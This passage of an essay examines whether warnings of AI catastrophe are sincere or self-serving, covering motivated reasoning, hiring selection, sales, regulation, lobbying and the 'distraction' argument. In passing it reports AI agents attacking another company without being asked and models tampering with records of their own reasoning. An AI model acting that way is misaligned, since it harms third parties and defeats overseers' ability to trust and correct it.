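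Both processes are plausible, but Ng's observation doesn't show that they occurred. AI improved very quickly in the same years, so people may have become more alarmed because of what they saw AI do. A researcher could separate the two causes by comparing people who knew the same facts but whose audiences either praised their warnings or laughed at them. The wish to be consistent also affects people who once said publicly that AI was harmless. Ng admits that any particular person's motives "are hard to guess", and says this is why he usually argues about the effects of policies.

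An essay in the British magazine Prospect suggests a different route to sincere belief, in which people in the industry came to believe a story they first told because it suited them. It accuses technology companies of cultivating a myth about brilliant men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding, so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves".

### What later experiments found

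People can talk themselves into a position. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) found this in a survey of 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating competitions. The organisers decided at random which teams argued for a motion and which argued against it, then gave them 15 minutes to prepare. One motion expressed regret that the European Union had introduced freedom of movement.

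Just before each debate, the researchers asked the debaters how likely relevant factual claims were to be true, and how likely teams arguing for the motion were to win most of the debates in other rooms. More accurate answers gave the debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize, so they had a reason to report what they really thought.

The debaters had already moved towards the side they had been randomly assigned. They were more inclined to believe facts that helped their case, and more confident that the case was strong. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation. There was only weak evidence of a shift in how they divided money between charities, one of which was linked to the motion. Hearing an hour of argument from both sides did not noticeably reduce these effects, and raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no statistically significant difference. More experienced debaters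 shifted less on the facts, but were just as prone to overrate their side's case.

The debaters could not pick positions they already agreed with, because the organisers' random draw "eliminates self-selection into positions", as two of the researchers wrote in Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020). People in AI, by contrast, choose whether to work for Anthropic or for a charity like Nadia's.

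The debating study supports the mechanism that Prospect proposes, but gives little idea of how strong it is in AI. Its effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory experiments. Nadia has argued one side for years, which may have moved her much further than 15 minutes of preparation would, but she has also had years to discover her mistakes. Schwardmann and colleagues also found that debaters whose beliefs already fit their side received higher scores, so believing one's own case may be rewarded.

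Some of the older evidence has held up less well. Kunda relied partly on experiments in which people argued for something they opposed and then came to oppose it less. Researchers at the time thought this happened only when people had freely chosen to make the argument, because only then would they feel foolish or bad about it and change their opinion to get rid of that feeling. Kunda therefore counted the change as motivated.

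*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, some students wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees, while others wrote a neutral essay. Those who argued for the increase became more favourable to it than those who wrote the neutral essay. But it made no significant difference whether the researchers stressed that they were free to refuse or simply told them to write.

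Arguing for a view therefore seems to change people's minds, perhaps because they are influenced by the arguments they have just thought of rather than because they want to avoid feeling foolish. Kunda had considered a simpler explanation of this sort, in which making a strong statement pulls the speaker's opinion towards it. She found it unlikely, partly because free choice appeared to matter. The failed replication weakens that reason but not the rest of her case, including the caffeine experiment, though she said that her account of biased memory search was "by no means ironclad".

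Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) review the field in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* and conclude that researchers have shown many times, in many settings, that people are more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach. It is still difficult to show that wanting the conclusion is the cause, because people often already believe the things they would like to be true. A voter may reject a study that criticises a favourite policy because the result is unwelcome, or because it contradicts everything else the voter has read.

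Hutmacher and colleagues describe a recent attempt to separate belief from preference. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the quality of an invented study. Only some knew the study's results. Both belief and preference contributed to biased judgements. Even this design can't completely separate them, since people may believe a policy works because they support it, or the reverse.

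The same difficulty arises with Nadia. If she spends a weekend looking for mistakes in a reassuring paper and accepts an alarming one after ten minutes, she may be protecting her career. She may also have good reasons to expect mistakes in the reassuring paper, as a physicist would in plans for a perpetual-motion machine. If her estimate fell soon after she took a job in another field, and nothing had changed in AI, that would be better evidence of motivated reasoning.

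A friend could also ask Nadia whether she would have accepted the reassuring paper's methods if they had led to an alarming result. In an experiment that Kunda cites, telling people to be objective did not make them fairer to research they disagreed with. Asking them how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result removed the bias.

### Selection

Nadia may have settled on one in ten as a student, before anyone paid her to think about AI. In that case her salary can't have caused her belief. The charity wanted someone who took the danger seriously, so it may well have hired her because of that belief. A classmate who thought the danger negligible went to work on databases.

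Suppose that 1,000 students examine the question carefully and 50 of them arrive at an estimate of one in ten or higher. Charities hire only people from this group, 40 in all. A journalist who calls the charities will find 40 experts who all agree. All 40 are honest, and none has bent an argument to please a donor. But their agreement mainly reflects whom the charities hire, and the journalist can correct for this by calling some of the other 960.

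To show selection, a cynic would need to know what people believed before they got their jobs, and how their views compare with those of equally qualified people who weren't hired. In the media, the cynic would need to compare the views of the guests producers invite with the range of opinion in the whole field.

Prospect offers some material for the second comparison. Coxon was a 27-year-old junior researcher whose resignation set off a political panic in September, although his warning was not new. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book about the danger in 2014, and governments had discussed it at summits. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10 per cent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered "Wow. Oh my god." The essay criticises interviewers for treating industry figures with this kind of awe while ignoring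 critics or putting them in a "sceptics box".

These examples suggest that alarm from an insider attracts attention, but they don't show how far coverage differs from AI researchers' views. Ng writes in The Batch that fear-mongering makes people more visible. If he is right, the public will hear more alarm than there is in the field, even if the attention hasn't changed any speaker's mind.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Coxon left Anthropic because he was worried. A company that builds AI is likely to lose employees who decide that nobody should build it, and people who already think so are unlikely to apply. Those who remain either see little danger or think they can justify working there despite it. Anthropic may attract people who fear AI and then lose the ones who fear it most, so we would have to ask both its staff and other experts to learn which group is more worried.

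### Usefulness

Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026) replied that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell AI. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, describes the warnings of Coxon, Amodei and others as part of the sale, "intentional or not". He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely deal with some work emails, and like Weiss-Blatt, he thinks danger makes AI more attractive to investors.

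Coxon and Serazio can therefore both be right. Coxon denied that insiders lie, whereas Serazio claimed that the warnings are useful to AI companies, and he accepts that the risks may be real. Serazio's claim can be tested by checking whether investors, customers and job applicants behave differently after a warning, without knowing what Coxon privately believes. Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, but the themes he mentions include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, which do not show that fear sells.

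Now suppose that donations to Nadia's charity double after her interview. This proves that her warning was useful, but the donations would have doubled whether she had lied, gradually talked herself into her estimate, been hired because she already held it, or weighed the evidence well. People lie more readily when they have something to gain, so the donations are a reason to check whether she did. To call her a liar, a cynic still needs evidence of what she believes, like the message to her colleague.

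Even proof that Nadia had planned to benefit would not show that her warning was insincere. She might save a sincere warning for the week of the charity's fundraising appeal, just as a doctor who earns a fee for every flu vaccination may send reminders in October and still believe in the vaccine. Trent's complaint that the timing of Amodei's September essay "was not subtle" has the same limit. If Amodei did choose the date with the listing in mind, he was using his fears for commercial purposes, but he could still have had those fears.

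Defenders of the AI companies can make the opposite mistake by treating sincerity as a complete answer. Albergotti's conclusion that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it" answers the charge of lying, but a sincere person can still be unreliable. If Nadia's rewards have pushed her estimate from one in fifty to one in ten, she believes what she says but overstates the danger fivefold. She may even be harder to correct than a liar, who at least knows the real figure. Investigators who read her private messages would find her saying "one in ten" there too.

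Intelligence and hard work don't reliably protect her either. Kunda describes a study in which people read arguments for and against raising the legal drinking age to 21. Those who cared most about the issue thought harder about both sets of arguments, but they also found more to object to in the side they disagreed with. Kunda treats this result as only suggestive, because those people held more extreme opinions from the start. But it fits the caffeine experiment, in which readers noticed the strengths of the research and still marked it down.

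The same four questions apply to people who say that AI is safe. In his letter in The Batch, Ng openly describes himself as strongly in favour of open-source AI, which strict safety laws could restrict, so his reassurance is useful to a cause he supports. He may also have persuaded himself by defending that cause for years, or he may have a large audience because many people in the industry like what he says. None of this makes him a liar, but he can be open about his loyalties and still have a bias he hasn't noticed.

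## Whether warning of danger pays

Critics say that frightening talk sells AI, brings in rules that hurt competitors, or draws attention away from harm that AI already does. If they are right, the effects should show in what investors pay, which bills companies support or oppose, and what voters and officials worry about.

### Sales

The sales theory is that danger makes AI look powerful. Cynics often cite GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to publish. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the meantime, it had set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion.

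The order of events doesn't show that Microsoft invested in OpenAI because of the scare over GPT-2, even though the scare looks like a successful publicity stunt. Microsoft employs many AI researchers, who could judge GPT-2 without the headlines. GPT-2 also brought in no sales, because OpenAI gave it away.

Claude Mythos is a better example for the cynics. In April 2026 Anthropic kept the model off general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and let selected organisations use it to look for flaws in their own systems. Banks need the same skill to repair their software as criminals need to break into it, so Anthropic's warning also described something banks would pay for. But Anthropic turned away other customers while the restriction lasted.

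The sales theory works less well for warnings that AI may escape human control. A company may win customers by saying its AI is powerful, but not by admitting that the AI sometimes acts outside its control. Amodei's September essay was closer to such an admission. He wrote about agents that had attacked another company without being asked to, which would tend to worry a business that wants AI to run its payroll.

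Some warnings make things more attractive. In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested warning labels on violent television programmes. *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* describes the two theories they compared. Labels might put viewers off by suggesting that a programme is harmful, or attract them by challenging their freedom to watch it. The experiments favoured the second theory. Labels increased interest, especially when the warning came from the US Surgeon General, and appealed particularly to people who dislike being told what to do. A label advising viewer discretion raised interest more than one that only mentioned violence.

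These findings fit GPT-2 and Mythos better than they fit Amodei's essay, because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to those models, whereas Amodei didn't tell anyone to stop using Claude. Choosing business software is also very different from choosing a film, since a company that chooses badly may lose its customers' records rather than just an evening.

Investors could react to the essay on Monday 14 September 2026, the first trading day after it appeared. By mid-morning Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI, had fallen, while Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft had risen, according to *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026). *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) quoted the investor Gene Munster as saying that several major AI stocks had dropped 4 to 8 per cent. Broadcom, another chip company, lost 4.8 per cent.

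These falls count against the view that fear makes AI attractive to investors, but Amodei had combined his warning with a proposal to slow down, so shares may have fallen simply because investors expected AI companies to buy fewer chips. Munster thought the market had overreacted, because he expected competition to prevent any serious slowdown, and he still believed that Anthropic's listing could be a "blockbuster". Anthropic had no share price that day. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers, benefited most clearly. It rose by nearly 14 per cent, so fear of AI may help security companies more than AI companies.

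Anthropic's early funding is stronger evidence that concern about danger can bring in money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had supported work on existential risk for years, led its first funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom an American jury later convicted of fraud, led the second, worth $580 million, in 2022. Both men had given money to people trying to make AI safer, and Anthropic's reputation for caution probably helped attract them. Together, the two rounds were less than 1 per cent of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised on the Nasdaq, but the company needed early funding to reach that point.

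If warning of extinction helped sell AI, we would expect the people with the most AI to sell to do it. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected statements about the danger from the heads of the largest technology companies in *a compilation of tech executives*, and found that most of them played it down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AI becoming as capable as humans. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, thought the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped", although Amazon later became one of Anthropic's largest investors.

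Nadella and Sundar Pichai of Google were partial exceptions. Nadella had also said that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and Pichai had named loss of control as a possible downside, but none of these men was using warnings about the end of the world to sell AI.

A cynic could reply that Microsoft and Amazon already had plenty of customers, whereas a young company needs attention. In that case, the young companies should have become more optimistic as they grew, and Lovely's quotations suggest that they did. In January 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", but by November he said he did not think humanity would go extinct. In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. A year later, he avoided giving an interviewer his current figure and said that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down".

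These changes suggest that both men responded to commercial pressure, although they may also have changed their minds about AI. But the changes also weaken the sales theory, because they imply that reassurance became more useful than alarm once there were large contracts to win. The pattern also doesn't explain why Amodei returned to alarm in 2026, just as his company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

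By then the large companies were less uniformly dismissive. Hassabis said that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward", and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, publicly discussed evidence that OpenAI's models had tampered with records of their own reasoning. Both remarks appear in Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, which also reported that Amazon did not support an industry-wide slowdown. In October Nadella warned about the security risks of AI models (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk’s Roadster, Nvidia’s Space AI Push, Nadella’s Security Warning*), which is a much milder warning than one about extinction.

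Huang changed his position the least. He told CBS in September that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, and that people who stirred up such fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", according to Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. He added that he did not know what their motives were. His interest is easier to identify, because Nvidia sells fewer chips if its customers slow down. But he accepted that AI safety was a legitimate concern, and in October he called for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

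Warnings of danger have probably helped Anthropic and OpenAI somewhat, mostly by attracting worried investors in their early years and drawing attention to a few restricted models. The benefit looks small for a company that already sells AI to thousands of businesses, and warnings about loss of control may well drive some of its customers away. Nvidia and Broadcom seem to gain nothing from such warnings.

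### Regulation in theory

The regulatory theory has a better academic pedigree. Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains how industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. It lists four things an industry may want from the state: money, barriers to new competitors, action against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. As an example of barriers to competitors, Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new major airline to start since its creation in 1938. His example of action against substitutes was the butter producers' wish to suppress margarine.

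Stigler also explained why voters let this happen. A barrier to new airlines is worth millions to each existing airline, so the airlines will hire lobbyists to protect it. The barrier costs each passenger only a few dollars, so hardly any passengers will study aviation law to save that money. Politicians therefore hear far more from the airlines than from passengers.

Rules can protect large companies even if nobody writes them for that purpose. Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $10 million a year in tests and paperwork. That is 20 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million a year, but 0.02 per cent for one that takes in $50 billion. If the law drives away competitors who would have taken 0.1 per cent of the large company's revenue, the large company spends $10 million on compliance and keeps $50 million in sales it would otherwise have lost.

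An exemption can remove most of this advantage. If the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53 does, the small company pays nothing, and the worst-affected company, with revenue just above the threshold, pays 2 per cent. That is still a hundred times the large company's burden, but a company of that size can afford lawyers. A badly placed threshold might discourage companies from growing past it.

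*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in the journal AI & Society, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and that few researchers have examined the problem in detail. The concern is reasonable. In May 2023, Altman proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable AI models, which is close to Stigler's barrier to entry.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how sincere campaigners can help people who profit from a regulation. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, quietly benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day.

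The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in 2023, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and company heads as the bootleggers. The comparison is useful because the Baptists are sincere and don't work for the bootleggers. It also fits the opponents of regulation. Volunteers who build open-source software may oppose a safety law on principle, while investors like Andreessen oppose it because they own shares in companies it would affect. The same person may also believe in a position and benefit from it.

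### Bills, lobbyists and campaign money

If safety laws benefited the largest AI companies, we would expect those companies to campaign for them. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess their largest models for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

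Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the bill, chiefly by limiting the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. After they made some of the changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A cynic can fairly point out that Anthropic spoke favorably of the bill only after getting some of the changes it wanted.

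SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the company with $50 million in revenue would rarely have had one. Ng and LeCun worried that the bill would hurt small companies indirectly. Many start-ups build on models that Meta and others give away, and if the bill made giving models away risky, even exempt start-ups would lose them. This objection is serious, but it is odd evidence of a plot by incumbents, since Meta was among the incumbents fighting the bill. Newsom vetoed it, complaining in part that it applied only to the largest models and might overlook smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

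SB 53, the Californian law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, is much milder. Anthropic was already publishing a safety protocol of the kind it requires, so complying cost the company little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.002 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. On the strongest cynical reading, Anthropic may have wanted to make its large rivals do the same, but several of them were already publishing similar protocols, so the advantage can't have been very large.

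New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act's sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, was running for Congress, and a campaign fund called Leading the Future had already named him as its first target. The fund had started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation, and its main backers included Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

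Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI said it was not funding the group. Even so, it is hard to believe that OpenAI's leaders secretly wanted strict safety laws while its president was paying to defeat the people who wrote them. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), a hostile opinion column, reported that Zuckerberg was also launching political funds to prevent AI regulation. It compared them to Fairshake, the fund cryptocurrency companies had used to frighten many members of Congress into giving them what they wanted.

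In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules and faces a larger fund on the other side. The donation matches what Amodei says in public, but a company that expected to profit from those rules would also make it, so it doesn't settle his motives. It does show that AI companies don't all have the same interest in regulation.

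The companies' ordinary lobbying budgets are similarly unequal. Federal disclosures show that in 2024 Anthropic spent about $720,000 on lobbying, OpenAI about $1.8 million, and Meta about $24 million. These totals cover lobbying on every subject, and Meta has many interests besides AI. But officials in Washington were much more likely to meet a lobbyist from a company that played down the risk of extinction than from one that warned about it.

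OpenAI's lobbying has differed most from its public statements. In May 2023, Altman asked Congress for regulation and also threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if its AI Act became too burdensome, though he quickly took the threat back. Lovely also cites an investigation that found Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, had lobbied to exempt models like the one behind ChatGPT from the Act. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI later called for mandatory national safety requirements, shortly before Amodei's essay in September 2026, and said it would continue to support some state laws.

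Huang has a different theory about what the companies want. "They're actually not asking for more laws," he told CBS. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." He is wrong about the first part, since both Amodei and OpenAI have asked for new laws. The second part deserves attention, because Amodei wants governments to help where competition law prevents companies from coordinating. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would also have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries. Such a defence could be worth far more to a large company than any burden on start-ups, because a single catastrophe could lead to enormous claims.

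Outside checks don't have to reward AI developers with protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, another Californian bill, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but it offers developers no such protection. To test whether a company is using safety to escape responsibility, one could ask whether it would still support independent audits without that protection.

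### Slowing down together

The proposal to slow down raises a more serious competition problem than SB 53 does. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, they may save money and keep their places in the market while customers wait longer for better products. In most industries such an agreement would be an illegal cartel. Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation of AI but opposed limits negotiated by the leading companies. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, as Asianet Newsable reported.

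Max von Thun, Europe director of the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, thinks many of the fears about AI are "very genuinely held". But he argued in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the companies have a real conflict of interest and that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel". He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic, which spend huge sums on their models, have little to stop customers from switching to cheaper alternatives.

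The cheaper product is often Chinese. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and run on their own computers. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the American companies' best models were just over four months ahead of the best open-weight ones. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning American officials about Chinese open-weight models since at least July, and that OpenAI reportedly supports stricter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the demand for pacing "very suspicious". She believes the companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety".

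Open-weight models threaten the American companies roughly as margarine threatened butter producers. Restricting these models is the most plausible way for safety rules to make Anthropic and OpenAI a lot of money, since even a partial ban would protect them from their cheapest competitors. But the models also carry real risks. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, explained that people can alter a model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, then publish the altered version. She thinks the harm from this outweighs the benefits to researchers.

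A slowdown that left out the open-weight developers would be bad for the companies proposing it. If the American companies had a lead of four months and agreed to work at half speed for eight months, they would make four months' worth of progress while their competitors made eight, and the lead would be gone. The competitors might also slow down if they depend on imitating American models, which would preserve some of the lead. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, called the pacing campaign a "ninja move" but warned that it could give open-source AI an advantage and make regulation more expensive.

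Even Anthropic seems to gain little from disclosure laws like SB 53. Restrictions on Chinese models or protection against lawsuits could benefit it greatly, and OpenAI would benefit too. Supporting safety rules also has drawbacks. Anthropic has made enemies in the White House, and it could lose far more than $10 million if its six-week training delay pushes back a product launch by six weeks. For a model that would add $5 billion a year to a company's revenue, a six-week delay would cost nearly $580 million.

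### Distraction

Bender and Hanna made the case for the distraction theory in 2023. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, adds a comparison with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 to discuss evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research so that governments would wait. He argues that AI executives found a new version of this trick, which is to talk about possible future harm to make the harm already happening seem minor.

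Kayser-Bril points out that Musk signed the March 2023 pause letter and that none of the executives who signed it paused. Musk founded xAI that same month. At the time, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination and deepfakes. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement that Altman and Amodei had signed, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. Kayser-Bril adds that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

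He thinks the executives probably noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it, and he doesn't claim that they planned this at a secret meeting. Even this milder version needs evidence that the talk of extinction caused the weaker rules. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, after von der Leyen's speech, and the Commission's main proposal to delay and simplify it came only in November 2025. By then, European leaders were worried about falling behind the United States and China, which could explain the proposal even if the talk of extinction played no part. The final Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, so the new fears appear to have added some rules.

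In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether stories about extinction make ordinary people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

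Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. In the second, they instead rated how likely each outcome was and how serious it would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

The extinction stories raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested. If the distraction theory were right, these ratings should have fallen. Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential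 ones.

One result favoured the distraction theory. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, found a statistically insignificant rise of 0.11 points. The fall in the second experiment is therefore more likely to be a fluke than a sign that extinction stories reliably make people care less about present harms, though a small effect remains possible.

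The experiments are good evidence of how people respond to reading five headlines once, but they did not test the effect of three years of such headlines, and they did not study politicians. A reader can worry about both killer machines and biased hiring software, but a minister who attends a summit on extinction has less time to work on a hiring law. *Big bang, low bar* describes how the risk of extinction from AI came to be discussed in the White House and Downing Street in 2023, and how *Nature*'s editors responded by urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Their complaint was about attention, which is limited, while concern may not be. A better test would measure how much time legislators spend on each kind of harm before and after a prominent warning.

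Altman himself provided the best evidence for the distraction theory. In 2023 he asked for regulation of future models while insisting that existing ones didn't need much. The software company Humanloop published a summary of a conversation in which he reportedly said it would be a big mistake to regulate or ban current models. Lovely notes that Humanloop later removed the post at OpenAI's request. Rules that apply only to future models are convenient for a company selling current ones, but someone who thought that only much more capable systems could threaten humanity would also propose them.

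Companies whose existing products draw the most complaints ought to gain the most from distraction. On this theory, Zuckerberg should warn of extinction constantly, because Meta's social networks already use AI on billions of people, but he has mostly dismissed the threat. OpenAI has more to gain than Anthropic because so many people use ChatGPT. Huang has reversed the accusation, calling fears of extinction a "distraction" in September 2026, and wants companies to put their engineers to work on safety and verification (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*).

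Shoker's complaint that such talk draws attention away from military AI may still be right, because the public rarely sees that work and few companies volunteer to discuss it. But the 2026 warnings were poorly suited to hiding harm in general. Amodei's main example was the attack on Hugging Face, which had already happened, and anyone who followed his advice to worry about the next swarm of agents would naturally ask what OpenAI had done about the last one.

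## Why a motive does not show that a belief is false

Suppose that Anthropic does profit from its warnings, whether through customers, investors or laws that hurt its rivals. Many people would take this as a sign that AI isn't really dangerous. To get from the profits to that conclusion, they need five steps. Let p stand for the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe:

1. Amodei gains if other people believe p.
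2. This gain explains why he asserts p.
3. Someone who asserts a thing for gain would assert it whether or not it was true.
4. Amodei's assertion is therefore no evidence for p.
5. Therefore p is false.

Few cynics write the argument out like this, and the careful ones stop before the last line. The same steps would have misled anyone who applied them to Jim Chanos, an American investor who told a *Fortune* reporter in early 2001 that the accounts of the energy company Enron looked wrong. Chanos had bet that Enron's share price would fall, so he stood to make money if others believed him, which was presumably one reason he was talking to reporters. The five steps lead to the conclusion that Enron's accounts were fine, but the company went bankrupt that December.

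### Where the steps fail

Evidence that someone could gain from making a claim doesn't show that they made it for that reason. A referee who grew up in New York has a possible motive for awarding a foul to a New York team, but he may have awarded it because he saw a foul. To show that the motive influenced him, a critic would need further evidence, such as a record of close decisions that favored New York far more often than other referees' decisions did.

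Amodei's case is harder, because his shares give him possible motives both for warning and for keeping quiet. A cynic could have attributed his silence to self-interest just as easily, so pointing to his shares doesn't explain why he chose to warn.

Even when a motive does influence a speaker's belief, the speaker may also have good evidence for it. If a mother wants to believe that her son did not break the neighbour's window, and she also saw him asleep in bed at the time, her wish does not weaken his alibi. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, imagines a more extreme case, in which a juror who has followed a trial closely ignores excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty and decides by tossing a coin. The juror has reached the verdict badly, but the evidence against the defendant is as strong as before, and another juror could use it to reach the same verdict properly. Likewise, if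 Amodei feared AI only because the fear made him feel important, any good evidence of danger would still be there for others to find.

People who speak for gain would often say the same thing whatever the truth was, but sometimes they gain only if what they say is true. If Enron had been sound, its share price would probably have held up and Chanos would have lost his bet. In his book *Bias* (2022), the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly imagines someone with an inborn belief that pit bulls are dangerous, which evolution might have favoured because people who waited for evidence got bitten. A critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests thinking of snakes instead. The belief that snakes are dangerous helps those who hold it only because snakes do bite.

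Kelly argues that people born with the belief that an animal is dangerous know that it is, even though they have no evidence. In *Bias, Knowledge, Skepticism, and Disagreement*, Kelly (2024) also writes that "biased believers can sometimes know". A reviewer disagrees about the inborn belief, and imagines a man who has a reliable inner compass but no reason to think he has one. Blindfolded and spun round at a party, the man points north correctly ten times in a row. The reviewer says he still doesn't know where north is, because to him each answer is like a guess. But whether or not he knows, the other guests have watched him succeed ten times and would be wise to follow him out of a forest.

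Most people who warn about AI cannot point to a record like that. Chanos found out within a year whether he was right, but someone who predicts a catastrophe without giving a date can attract attention or investment now, and the prediction may never be tested. A cynic therefore has fairly good reason to suspect that some people would go on warning about AI even if it were safe.

The last step, from a worthless warning to a false belief, has no similar support. A smoke alarm that rings all day, fire or no fire, is not evidence that your kitchen is burning or that it is safe. If Amodei's warning is worthless, a listener should return to what they thought before hearing it. A cynic may reply that they already thought a catastrophe very unlikely, since predictions of the end of the world have a poor record. That is a reasonable starting point, but it rests on how often such predictions come true,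 not on Amodei's shares.

A motive can count against a claim in one indirect way. If a company could gain billions by proving a danger and has full access to its own models, we would expect it to produce the best evidence there is. If it produced only a few anecdotes, that would suggest that nothing better exists. But to argue this, a cynic has to examine the company's evidence and find it weak, and the appeal to motives was supposed to make that unnecessary.

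### Bulverism and its relatives

In 1941 the British writer C. S. Lewis gave the name "Bulverism" to the habit of assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. He named it after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father argue, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he need never refute anybody again.

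Lewis gives the example of a man who works out that he has a large balance at the bank. If you suspect wishful thinking, you can find out whether he is right only by checking his sums, not by studying his psychology. His wishes matter only if the sums are wrong, in which case they may help explain the mistake. Lewis argued that critics have to prove a belief is mistaken before they explain why someone holds it. He was defending Christianity against people who explained it as a comforting wish, and the C.S. Lewis Institute makes the same reply to Freud and Marx, arguing that wishing for something proves neither that it exists nor that it doesn't.

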